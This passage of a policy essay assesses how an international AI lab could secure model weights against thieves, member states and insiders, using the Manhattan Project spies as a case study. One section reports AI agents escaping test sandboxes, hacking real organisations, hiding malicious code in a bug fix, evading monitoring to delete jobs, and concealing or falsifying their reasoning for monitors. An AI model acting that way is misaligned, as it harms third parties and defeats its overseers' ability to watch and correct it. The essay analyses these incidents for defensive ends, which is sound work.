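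The public record probably understates how often AI companies are breached, because most had no duty to report such incidents when IAPS wrote. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no connection to a foreign government.

Outsiders can also use a model without stealing it. The site rud.is reports that in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a digital key to several models. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release because of its hacking ability. The contractors had access to it for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of the problem, and said that nobody had accessed the weights. A joint lab would also have suppliers and outside testers, so its security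 would depend on how much access it gave them.

Anthropic also tries to stop rivals from training imitations on its models' answers. It shortens or rewrites some of the reasoning its models show, which makes the text less useful for training. It describes this defence as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate evasion, and expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as it closes off such routes.

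### Models that got out

In 2026 AI companies also disclosed several failures of containment. The most serious began in a test of OpenAI's models. Agents, which are AI models that carry out computer tasks on their own, found an unknown flaw in their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to confine them. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, weeks before the breach came to light. Staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test could continue. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

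The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Among more than 141,000 runs, it found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The models had not needed to escape the test environment, because an outside tester had left the internet connection open by mistake. Their instructions had stated that they had no internet access. Anthropic says it had largely been relying on a single layer of defence. It suspects that the models explained away signs that the systems were real and were too willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

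Days earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access for a hacking test. In ten of 122 runs, the models acted against real targets. According to rud.is, one model tried to plant malicious code in a public software project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix and then used a second account to approve the change.

Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) stresses that OpenAI and Anthropic had relaxed the models' safeguards for their tests, and that the models were trying to complete their assigned tasks. Experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. A working air gap would have kept all these models off the internet, but it would not have made OpenAI's staff take the alert seriously, and a model can also do damage inside a developer's own network. At Anthropic, an agent that had escaped monitoring deleted a large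 number of computing jobs on a highly sensitive cluster. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident but has no record to check this against.

Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to probe or leave a test environment as they happen, and has strengthened its riskiest sandboxes. It says that no model in the recent internal tests it reviewed broke through its own sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, although some exploited mistakes in the set-up. Published plans for handling a real escape are limited. ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content* reports that Guidelight AI Standards graded five companies on such plans and gave OpenAI the highest score, 3 out of 5. The grades cover only published plans, and companies may have better ones that they keep private.

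More capable models may be harder to contain. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

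OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that its responsibility begins in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

The sources are anonymous and Mills does not describe the tests, so it is unclear whether the models broke out of sandboxes or merely ignored instructions. But the account is consistent with the summer's incidents. Researchers also told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Monitoring depends partly on reading that reasoning, so a joint lab that contained a model securely might still not know what the model was trying to do.

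### Would an exempt lab be any safer?

Some critics of MAGIC would ban frontier training everywhere, including in the joint lab. They argue that computing power should be limited because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that making the lab international does not change that. In their view, countries will want to train above the limit themselves if it is known to be safe, and MAGIC should not do so either until then. They also think a ban without exceptions is easier to defend politically, because people may accept that a technology is too dangerous for anyone to build, but are less likely to accept that a selected group should build it despite the danger.

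Defenders of a joint lab can reply that it could go more slowly than competing companies. A company that stops to study a worrying model may lose customers and investors to a rival, while a lab with a monopoly could stop for years. Recent events give this some support. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach its "critical" threshold. OpenAI still said it would release the model widely soon, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring, and paused some riskier training for several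 weeks after the July incidents. Anthropic distinguishes such decisions from slowing the whole field, which it says requires coordination between companies and governments.

Going slowly helps only if the lab uses the time to learn how to make models safe, and stops if it fails. Thiergart believes that no containment could indefinitely hold a system far more intelligent than people, but that good containment could give researchers time to find better solutions. On that view, the critics are right about a lab that keeps building stronger models on a slower schedule, but their argument is weaker against one that studies models it can already control and needs strong evidence of safety before going further. This restraint would depend on the ban holding elsewhere. If members suspected a secret project, they would press the joint lab to speed up, and its advantage over a company would shrink.

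### How AI changes attack and defence

AI models can now do some of the work that RAND's levels assume requires skilled specialists. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that AI has "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between state-backed operations and individuals. A criminal gang with good models might therefore carry out an attack that RAND would have expected only from an intelligence agency. A lab that meets the formal requirements of SL3 may stop fewer attackers than RAND intended in 2024. States still have an advantage in bribing staff, tampering with equipment and gaining physical access, which AI can't replace as easily.

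Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws first. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They argued that defenders can use AI to repair weaknesses that have built up over years, if they act before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic had tried to provide this head start by giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview to secure important software. But restrictions can hold defenders back. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, of the security company Corridor, who says that White House limits have made models harder to use for defence.

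A joint lab with the world's best models would be well placed to use them to search its own systems for weaknesses before anyone else could. Anthropic already has its models look for ways out of its sandboxes. But the lab's strongest potential attacker might be the model inside it, and its air gap would delay repairs, because staff would have to check and test each software update before bringing it in. The delay would matter less if the lab ran fewer programs.

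AI models have also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, which can be much harder to repair than software flaws. A software flaw usually affects one program and can be fixed with an update, while a serious weakness in an encryption method affects every system that uses it, and replacing the method everywhere can take years. Even then, anyone who copied a file encrypted with the old method can still break the encryption and read it. For a lab, this threatens research methods more than weights, which go out of date sooner.

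Some SL5 protections would fail together in that case. Two encryption devices in a row do not protect against a weakness in a method they share, and splitting a key among several custodians is useless if a thief can read the file without the key. Mills reports that an unreleased Claude model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, so a lab should not assume that today's encryption will survive for decades. Air gaps, guarded rooms and physical caps on outgoing data depend much less on secret keys, so they matter more as confidence in encryption falls.

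## What changes when several countries share the secrets?

Guarded rooms, air gaps and two-person rules work when everyone operating them wants to keep the same people out. The countries that own a joint lab would agree to exclude some outsiders but might not trust one another. Any of them might want a private copy of the model, and most would have their own citizens inside the building.

How much this matters depends on the alternative. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that an international project could be more secure than private companies, because governments would be more involved. He thinks it could be less secure than a project run by the United States alone, because more parties would take part.

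Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, also weigh a joint lab against a national "AGI Manhattan Project". They model the joint lab's daily procedures and decision-making on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, and discuss how it could respond to global security threats from advanced AI. These laboratories are a useful guide to containing something dangerous, but less useful on shared ownership, because each is normally under the authority of one government, whose police can search the building and whose courts can try the staff.

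### When the thief is a member

AI Frontiers describes how a hostile state might attack an AI project in several ways at once. Hackers would try to break in while spymasters recruited agents at every level of the staff and a logistics team tampered with equipment. Other specialists would study the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues to the model's design, and a physical raid would be the last resort.

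Membership would make most of this easier. Some of the staff would be a member government's own citizens, perhaps on leave from its ministries, so it would already have a way to approach them. Its companies might supply the equipment, and its officials would know the security rules because they would have helped write them.

A member would also be harder to punish than an outsider. The other members might depend on its money, chips or territory, and expelling it after it had stolen a model would create a rival with that model. They might prefer to deal with a suspected theft quietly, which would weaken the deterrent for everyone else.

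MacAskill's plan relies partly on giving countries less reason to steal. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would still get cheap, restricted access to the project's models and a share of its profits. Members would get more. But a government that fears losing its access may still want a copy that nobody can switch off. Even friendly governments could fall out over this. MacAskill lists ways other democracies might pressure the United States into a joint project, including building their own AI and threatening to sell the weights to China.

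*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the risks of cooperation between open rivals: it can advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive technology, and give a malicious partner an opportunity to do harm. How serious these risks are depends on the research subject. The paper finds that research on verifying agreements and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals. Training a frontier model together would carry all three risks. Goldstein and Salib deliberately accept the risk of exposing sensitive technology in their proposed lab, since its two owners are supposed to learn each other's methods.

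### Vetting across borders

Each country grants its own security clearances. To vet someone properly, investigators need police, tax and bank records, and interviews with people who have known the candidate for years. A foreign agency usually has no legal right to gather this information. Each member country would therefore have to trust the others' vetting for most of the staff, as the United States trusted Britain's vetting of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team on the wartime atomic bomb project who was spying for the Soviet Union.

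The usual warning signs are also much less useful. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes an American-led project with checks on citizenship and family ties. At a laboratory owned by nine countries, nearly all staff are foreigners to most of the owners and have relatives abroad.

Honest employees can come under pressure too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a researcher who visits a hostile home country, where officials demand confidential research ideas before letting the researcher leave. A company can treat such a trip as a risk and restrict it, but if the home country co-owns the lab, the trip counts as ordinary leave.

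Some governments can also claim a legal right to their citizens' help. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and organisations to support its intelligence services. Democracies can compel help too, though their powers are often narrower. Under a 2018 Australian law, for example, agencies can order technology companies to help them reach encrypted data. The UN Charter tries to deal with divided loyalty by forbidding UN staff to take instructions from any government and forbidding governments to influence them. A joint lab could copy these rules, but it could not by itself protect an employee's family at home.

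*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that security against a superpower is implausible. Closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme effort and would deprive a country of the foreign talent its leading companies depend on. The paper recommends the lower goal of security against well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. RAND's newer designs for centres that only run models suggest that this conclusion is too pessimistic for a small facility with fixed software. It is a more serious objection to a joint research lab, which could not exclude foreigners.

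### How likely is one bad insider?

Even careful vetting leaves a risk that grows with the number of people cleared. Suppose a lab clears 2,000 people, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting to steal, leak or sabotage. This rate is only illustrative, because nobody knows the true one. If each person's choice is independent of the others', the chance that all 2,000 stay loyal for a year is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. The chance that at least one person betrays the lab is therefore about 18% over one year and about 63% over five.

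Cutting the cleared staff from 2,000 to 200 lowers the yearly chance of at least one traitor to about 2%. In a lab of 2,000, if 200 come from a country with poor vetting and each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning, the yearly chance for the whole lab rises to about 32%. Those 200 people then account for more than half of the expected number of traitors.

The calculation assumes that whether one person turns traitor is independent of whether others do, which is doubtful in any organisation and especially in an international one. In a crisis, a government might approach all its citizens at the lab in the same week. For a given average risk per person, this correlation makes a year without any traitors more likely, but it also means that a year with one traitor may have many.

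Bunching is particularly dangerous for rules that require two people to act together. Suppose that each year, two custodians of the weights each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of turning. The chance that both turn in the same year is then 1 in 100 million. If there is instead a 1% chance that their common government orders both to turn and they obey, the risk is a million times greater. A joint lab should therefore require the two to come from different countries, preferably ones unlikely to conspire.

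### How NATO and the Five Eyes do it

NATO members have shared secrets for more than 70 years. Each member has a national authority that vets the country's citizens and protects the alliance's secrets on its territory. NATO's Office of Security inspects these national systems, but the members do not repeat one another's investigations. To see a document, a person needs both a clearance and a job that requires it. The country that produced a secret keeps control of it, and the others need its permission to pass it outside the alliance.

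The Five Eyes is a closer intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement on intercepting and decoding foreign communications. That agreement made sharing the default and covered both the messages and the techniques for breaking codes, which are the closest parallel to algorithmic secrets. But the partners still withhold some information, and American agencies mark some documents as closed to all foreigners.

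The case of Herman Simm shows what can happen when every member relies on national vetting. Simm was a senior official in Estonia's defence ministry and headed the department that protected classified information, including NATO's. Russian intelligence had recruited him in 1995, nine years before Estonia joined the alliance, so when NATO admitted Estonia, the other members were depending on a Russian agent's department to keep agents out. Estonia arrested him in 2008, and a court sentenced him the following year to 12 and a half years in prison.

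NATO survived the betrayal, as it has survived others. It can change its plans and codes after a leak, and much of what it shares goes out of date, but a joint lab could not change a stolen model. NATO has also guarded its most dangerous knowledge more closely than the rest. The United States gives its allies the information they need to plan and train with American nuclear weapons, but the alliance's arrangements do not include the designs. A joint lab would have to share something much closer to the designs, at least with the researchers who built its models.

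MacAskill chose the Five Eyes countries as founding members partly because they already have ways to share sensitive information. His other four founders, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, matter for making advanced chips. The Netherlands and Germany belong to NATO, but Japan and South Korea belong to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes, so the nine countries would need a new agreement to share secrets. The safety of those secrets would depend largely on the country with the weakest protection. MacAskill would also invite other countries, including China, to buy shares and join later, but would not give them a part of the key to the model weights.

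Countries can share some secrets and withhold others. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) proposes three tiers of information for the government institutes that test AI models. The institutes would share the first by default, decide on the second case by case, and share the third, the most sensitive, only with partners they strongly trust. The tiers are meant to prevent leaks of capabilities and to keep companies willing to cooperate. A joint lab's members could use the same tiers, but a government helping to pay for the lab might resent being denied the most sensitive information.

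### The host state

The draft SL5 standard requires each weight enclave to fit inside a single facility. Thiergart and colleagues made the rule for technical reasons, but it has a political consequence because one country controls the territory wherever the model is running. That country supplies the electricity and could measure how the facility uses it. It issues visas, so it could keep out another member's engineers, and its customs officers could stop a shipment of encrypted disks. Its police or soldiers would respond to an alarm, so the other members would need its protection even while they worried about what it might do.

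NATO had a fairly mild experience of this in 1966, when France withdrew from the alliance's integrated military command and told allied headquarters and foreign troops to leave French soil. The main headquarters moved to Belgium the following year. An AI lab would find moving much harder, because it would need another site with enough power and shielded buildings, and it could take its chips only if the host allowed it.

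Belfield's plan would make the United States the dominant host. The computing clusters would be there, and American agencies would handle physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Allies would have limited access, as they do in the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produces the F-35 warplane. This would avoid many disputes over who is responsible for security, but leave the other members with little protection against the United States.

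Such dependence already worries countries that cannot build frontier models. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University in Sweden, notes that Europe's strongest available cyber capability comes from a private company, under a licence that a foreign government can revoke. Like Abecassis and colleagues, it proposes that mid-sized economies develop models together. However, the partners would still depend on whichever of them hosted the machines.

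MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, with shutdown switches as a further safeguard. No single host could then seize all the machines. But if the same model ran at several sites, each site would need its own copy of the weights, and any host could try to seize the copy on its territory.

A lab with several owners would also have to decide who certifies that its building is fit to hold secrets. American rules for sealed rooms normally require a government official to do this. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues give the job to the organisation's own chief security officer or site manager, which makes sense for a company with one board. In a joint lab, members would probably want to see the inspection results themselves or send their own inspectors, so more people would know the building's weaknesses.

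### Immunities and departures

International organisations usually have legal protection from the countries where they work. A 1946 convention makes UN premises and archives inviolable, so the local police cannot search them without permission. It also protects UN officials from prosecution for their official acts. The secretary-general can waive an official's immunity, and must do so when the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

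A joint lab would have good reason to want similar rules. Without them, the host country could invent criminal charges against another member's scientists or seize documents under a search warrant. But the same rules could slow the investigation of a real theft. Although spying is unlikely to count as an official duty, investigators might still need the organisation's consent to search an office or question an employee, and the suspect could fly home before they got it. The home government might then refuse to extradite its own citizen, particularly if it had ordered the theft.

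The founding treaty could reduce this problem. Members could agree in advance to waive immunity for theft and sabotage, and staff could consent to searches by an internal security service drawn from several countries. That service would still need a national court to imprison anyone, so MAGIC's threat of prison for leakers depends on every member's willingness to prosecute its own citizens.

When a member country leaves, the lab can change its locks and passwords, but the departing researchers remember what they learned. Dividing the work into compartments protects less against this than against a single spy. If a country has one researcher in each of 20 compartments, none of them knows the whole method, but their government can bring all 20 home and put the pieces together. To prevent this, the lab would have to keep each country's citizens out of some important compartments, which means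 no member would ever fully know what it was funding.

Britain's departure from the European Union is a modest example of what happens when a member leaves a shared project. British companies had helped develop the encrypted service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, which governments and armed forces use. The EU would not let Britain continue with the most sensitive work as a non-member, but British engineers kept the expertise they already had. An individual who leaves can do far more damage, as A. Q. Khan did when he took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands home to Pakistan.

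Expulsion can also be expensive for the remaining members. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, after Turkey bought a Russian air defence system that might have gathered information about the aircraft. Turkish firms made more than 900 of the plane's parts, so the programme had to find other suppliers. In a joint lab, the expelled member might be the one that makes the chips or runs one of the data centres.

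Departures would be more serious still under an earlier CIGI proposal, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which would allow very high-risk AI only inside an international joint lab and ban anything more dangerous until better safety measures existed. A government that left both the lab and the convention would no longer consider itself bound by those limits, and its researchers would return with recent experience of the world's most advanced project. MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, although it is written as an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever comes first.

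### Splitting the key among nine countries

MacAskill wants to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has produced AGI. If it proves technically possible, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide control over decryption among the nine founding members. At least two-thirds of them (six) would have to agree before anyone could use the weights, so any four could block their use.

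Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, an annotated version of the proposal, suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing. If two people must agree, the secret can be the height at which a sloping straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each person gets a different point on the line, away from that axis. The two points together determine the line and therefore the secret. One point alone reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. To require six people, the method uses a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine, so five members who pooled their shares would still know nothing about the key. In practice, computers do this with a limited set of whole numbers rather than a drawing.

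It makes sense to split the key rather than the model. Each share in this scheme is about as long as the secret, so splitting a one-terabyte model would give each member a terabyte to store, while a key is only a few dozen characters long. Every member could then keep the whole encrypted model, which would be useless without the key.

Unlocking the weights takes at least six members, and 84 different groups of six could do it. Twenty-eight of those groups exclude the United States, so the other founders could unlock the weights without it, and the United States would need three partners to stop them. The Five Eyes countries could block a decision, but they would be one member short of being able to unlock the weights themselves.

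This is far safer than giving each country a complete copy. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of breaking into each country's store, independently of the others. With nine complete copies, the chance of getting at least one is about 61%. With nine shares, six of which are needed, the chance of getting enough is about 1 in 16,000. The advantage would be smaller if the countries used the same software or security company, since one flaw might then expose several shares. The thief would also need the encrypted file.

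A split key would be less useful once the model started running because, as Thiergart and colleagues note, the weights would then be unencrypted in the accelerators' memory. During a months-long training run approved by six governments, the host would not need anybody's share of the key if it could extract the weights from the chips or take over the running system. A research lab's staff would be training, testing or studying its best model every day, so a split key would mainly protect older models, backups and copies in transit.

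Confidential computing could reduce this weakness. Before releasing the key, members could require the chips to prove which code they were running, a process called attestation. They could also make the permission expire daily, so a host that took over the building would soon need six members' approval again. But expiry only works if the chips still enforce it after the takeover. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of today's commercial systems exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. They also report that some memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the ordinary processor beside the accelerator. A host state could have years of physical access to both.

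MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a recent test of this method, in which AVERI, an institute that develops independent audits of AI, evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both sides approved the code, and then the model's weights and AVERI's test questions entered a protected enclave in encrypted form. Neither side could see the other's material. This is encouraging for members that want to examine a model without receiving a copy. But Google owned both the enclave and the weights, so the test did not show that an enclave can protect weights from its owner.

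A country that left the project could keep its share of the key. The other members could re-encrypt the model under a new key and issue new shares, but anyone who had saved the old encrypted file could still open it with six old shares. The members would have to trust one another to destroy the old shares, since nobody can prove that no copies remain.

### Whether suspicion can help

Distrust among the owners could make some attacks harder. MacAskill expects countries in a coalition to demand checks on one another, because each fears the others might leave it powerless. He is mainly concerned with preventing a dictatorship, but the same fear could improve security. Engineers from several countries might review important code before it ran. Two rival members could each provide one of the paired encryption devices that the draft SL5 standard requires on long-distance links, so a back door in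 one device would not be enough to read the traffic. A company under pressure from its own government has no comparable group of foreign colleagues looking for back doors.

These checks would be most useful against tampering and takeover, where it helps to have more people watching. They would be less useful against theft, because people usually have to see a secret to check it. If engineers from nine countries reviewed all the training code, a back door would be harder to insert, but all the engineers would learn how to train the model. Members could limit what each engineer learned by having small mixed teams review different parts of the code, although every team might then miss a hidden fault that depended on several parts.

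Suspicion could also make it harder to catch spies. Suppose one member learns from a secret agent abroad that an employee from another member state is passing on information. Telling the lab's security office might reveal the agent, especially if people from the suspect's country work there. The member might warn only the governments it trusts, or wait until it has evidence from another source. The employee would keep their access in the meantime.

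## Did the wartime atomic bomb project keep its secrets?

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Hausenloy and colleagues base their confidence in MAGIC's secrecy on this project, pointing out that the US military hid the project's nature from 1942 onward even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The United States, Britain and Canada shared the work under an agreement made in Quebec in 1943, and British scientists moved into American laboratories.

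The project hid the bomb from Germany, Japan and most Americans, but not from the Soviet Union, which heard of the idea before the project began and had valuable design information before the war ended.

### How the army hid the project

The US Army took over the work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US government's National Counterintelligence Center, Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". Small teams could not discuss one another's work. Managers divided up factory blueprints so nobody could work out the whole plan and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At one uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, managers gave workers a plausible but false account of what it produced.

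The laboratories had similar rules. Chicago was developing the reactors that would make plutonium, while Los Alamos, in New Mexico, was designing the bomb. A 1943 agreement listed what the two could tell each other and named the people allowed to do so. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020), a study by a historian at Los Alamos, explains that scientific staff there had broad access to information, while everyone else learned only what their tasks required.

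Undercover agents posed as painters, gamblers and hotel staff. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos and checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for revealing stories. In June 1943 the government asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or plutonium. Most members of Congress voted for the project's money without knowing what it was for, and officials briefed only seven congressional leaders in 1944.

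Information still leaked. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the project's declassified security history in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943, investigators heard that clergymen in the South were preaching about the energy in uranium 235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. One newspaper report named Los Alamos and its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, according to the Nuclear Museum. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy blog that shortly before the bomb's use, Washington politicians and journalists regarded the army's work on an atomic weapon as an "open secret".

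These leaks did not give the Axis powers the bomb. No German or Japanese spy penetrated the project, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history. But the army had to keep the project's existence secret for only about three years, during a war. According to FAS, the project's own history attributed secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. A joint lab's staff would come from several countries and might have to keep its secrets for decades.

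### What the Soviet Union learned

Soviet intelligence heard about British and American discussions of a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the army's project began. OSTI names John Cairncross, the private secretary of a British official, as the likely source. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to warn Stalin. Flerov had noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and this secrecy suggested that they were working on a weapon.

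The most damaging spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled from the Nazis to Britain. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and offered to help Soviet intelligence later that year. After moving to New York, he worked on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the kind of uranium a bomb needs. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where compartmentalisation offered little protection against a spy in his position because theoretical physicists had to understand much of the bomb to do their jobs. Carr notes that Fuchs could attend meetings across the laboratory's divisions and was almost unique among senior researchers in knowing both how to design the bomb and how to produce material for it.

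Fuchs passed on written data about gaseous diffusion and the design of the bomb, and later about British research. In April 1945 Moscow told its New York office that the information was "of great value", according to a decrypted cable quoted in *A review of Atomic* (Dombey, 2010). American codebreakers later read some of these messages in a programme called Venona. The cables described a source whose movements matched Fuchs's, but Britain could not use them in court. The prosecution therefore relied on his confession in January 1950, and the court sentenced him to 14 years. In the confession, reproduced in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he admitted handing over information as late as February or March 1949, more than seven years after he started.

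In November 1944, Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, volunteered to help Soviet intelligence. He described implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze the bomb's plutonium core until it sets off a chain reaction. A Soviet cable decrypted by the US Venona project gave his full name, and the FBI learned of the spying in the early 1950s. Hall admitted nothing under questioning, and the government dropped the matter because it did not want to reveal its codebreaking in court. The public learned of his spying only when the government released the cables in 1995.

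David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, made moulds for the explosives that compressed the bomb's core. The security rules worked well enough that he did not know the work was for an atomic bomb. His wife Ruth told him, after learning it from the Soviet spy ring that wanted to recruit him. He then supplied sketches, a description of the bomb and names of other possible recruits. The FBI found Greenglass in 1950 through Harry Gold, a courier who had also worked with Fuchs.

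Historians publicly identified the fourth known Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. He was an army technician who worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, could not establish exactly what he passed on. His Soviet contact, a New York lawyer, boasted to an FBI informant that it was "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but a 1947 Soviet message described Seborer's group as hardly used. Carr thinks compartmentalisation would have severely limited what Seborer could steal. The FBI did not understand the case until 1955, four years after he had left the country.

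The Canadian branch also had a spy, Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Montreal who had visited the Chicago laboratory. He gave the Soviet Union a written report and small samples of uranium. In 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed May, who received a ten-year sentence. The seriousness of the case remains disputed. In *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy suspected that May had revealed nearly everything important he knew, including about plutonium reactors. Dombey considers the samples useful but hardly of major importance, and cites a British history's finding that May had no contact with weapon information. May's colleague Bruno Pontecorvo fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. The committee could not prove that Pontecorvo had spied before then, but OSTI says he had.

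The project's security officers caught some Soviet sources at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories, and either dismissed them or had the army draft them and post them elsewhere. But they found none of the four spies at Los Alamos during the war. They questioned the physicist Richard Feynman about coded puzzles in letters to his wife, according to the Nuclear Museum, while Klaus Fuchs, one of the four spies, had a reputation for following the rules scrupulously. The spies were eventually exposed through intercepted cables, a defector, an informant and one spy's confession leading to another. A joint lab would need its members' intelligence services to share leads of this kind, because watching its own staff might not be enough.

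Security officials also misread the lack of evidence of espionage. The project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had stopped spies from passing on any substantial information (Aftergood, 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*), but the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was already at Los Alamos that year.

### Whose word the Americans took

Britain gave the Americans written assurances that Fuchs, May and Pontecorvo were loyal. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Groves's organisation did not ask what evidence supported these assurances, because Britain was a sovereign nation. The Quebec Agreement had not specified how the partners should vet their staff. During the war, the army vetted the project's staff itself. AI Frontiers says that the FBI rigorously checked everyone on the project, but the committee found that the FBI had no responsibility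 for vetting them until 1947.

The assurances concealed doubts about Fuchs. The British government knew in 1941 that Gestapo reports had named him as a communist, but could not check the accusation. *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) uses files from the British security service, MI5, to show that Fuchs received clearance despite MI5's concerns. Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had recruited Fuchs, vouched for his trustworthiness. Other scientists with communist sympathies also received clearance because winning the war came first. One MI5 officer thought Fuchs would be less of a risk in America, where it would be harder to contact communists. Britain decided not to tell the Americans too much about his background.

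The dependence continued after the war. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months in 1947 but found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting Soviet contacts. That November, Britain sent him to Washington for a conference on which wartime secrets the partners could publish.

The Americans' own vetting was unreliable. The spies Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were all Americans, and Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League at 16. Groves also put speed ahead of security when choosing staff. When a counterintelligence officer suspected that Oppenheimer might still have links to the Communist Party, Groves ordered his clearance because he was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later wrote that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him.

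An all-American project would therefore have avoided Fuchs but still had at least three spies at Los Alamos. It would also have been slower. The committee reported that American scientists almost unanimously thought they could not have finished in the available time without British and Canadian colleagues. A joint lab would face a similar choice, since AI Frontiers cites figures suggesting that nearly half of leading AI researchers are originally from China. The more useful lesson from the Fuchs case is that partners should share any doubts about the people they clear, as well as the clearance decision. They would have to agree on this in advance, because a government trying to place its own scientists has a reason to withhold those doubts.

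### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test. OSTI describes the design as virtually identical to the American one. Estimates of how much longer the Soviet programme would have needed without spies vary widely.

| Who made the estimate | Time saved | Spying included |
|---|---|---|
| Groves and Oppenheimer, 1950 | Up to about 1 year | Fuchs |
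| William Laurence, *New York Times* science writer, 1950 | At least 3 years, possibly 10 | Fuchs |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | At least 18 months | Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Greenglass and May |
| OSTI, drawing on later historians | At least 12–18 months | All Soviet spying on the project |

The first three estimates were made in the shock that followed Fuchs's arrest. The committee based its figure on the American programme, which it judged would have been at least 18 months further ahead if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945. This measures how much research the stolen information could replace, but a programme also needs factories and materials before it can use that information.

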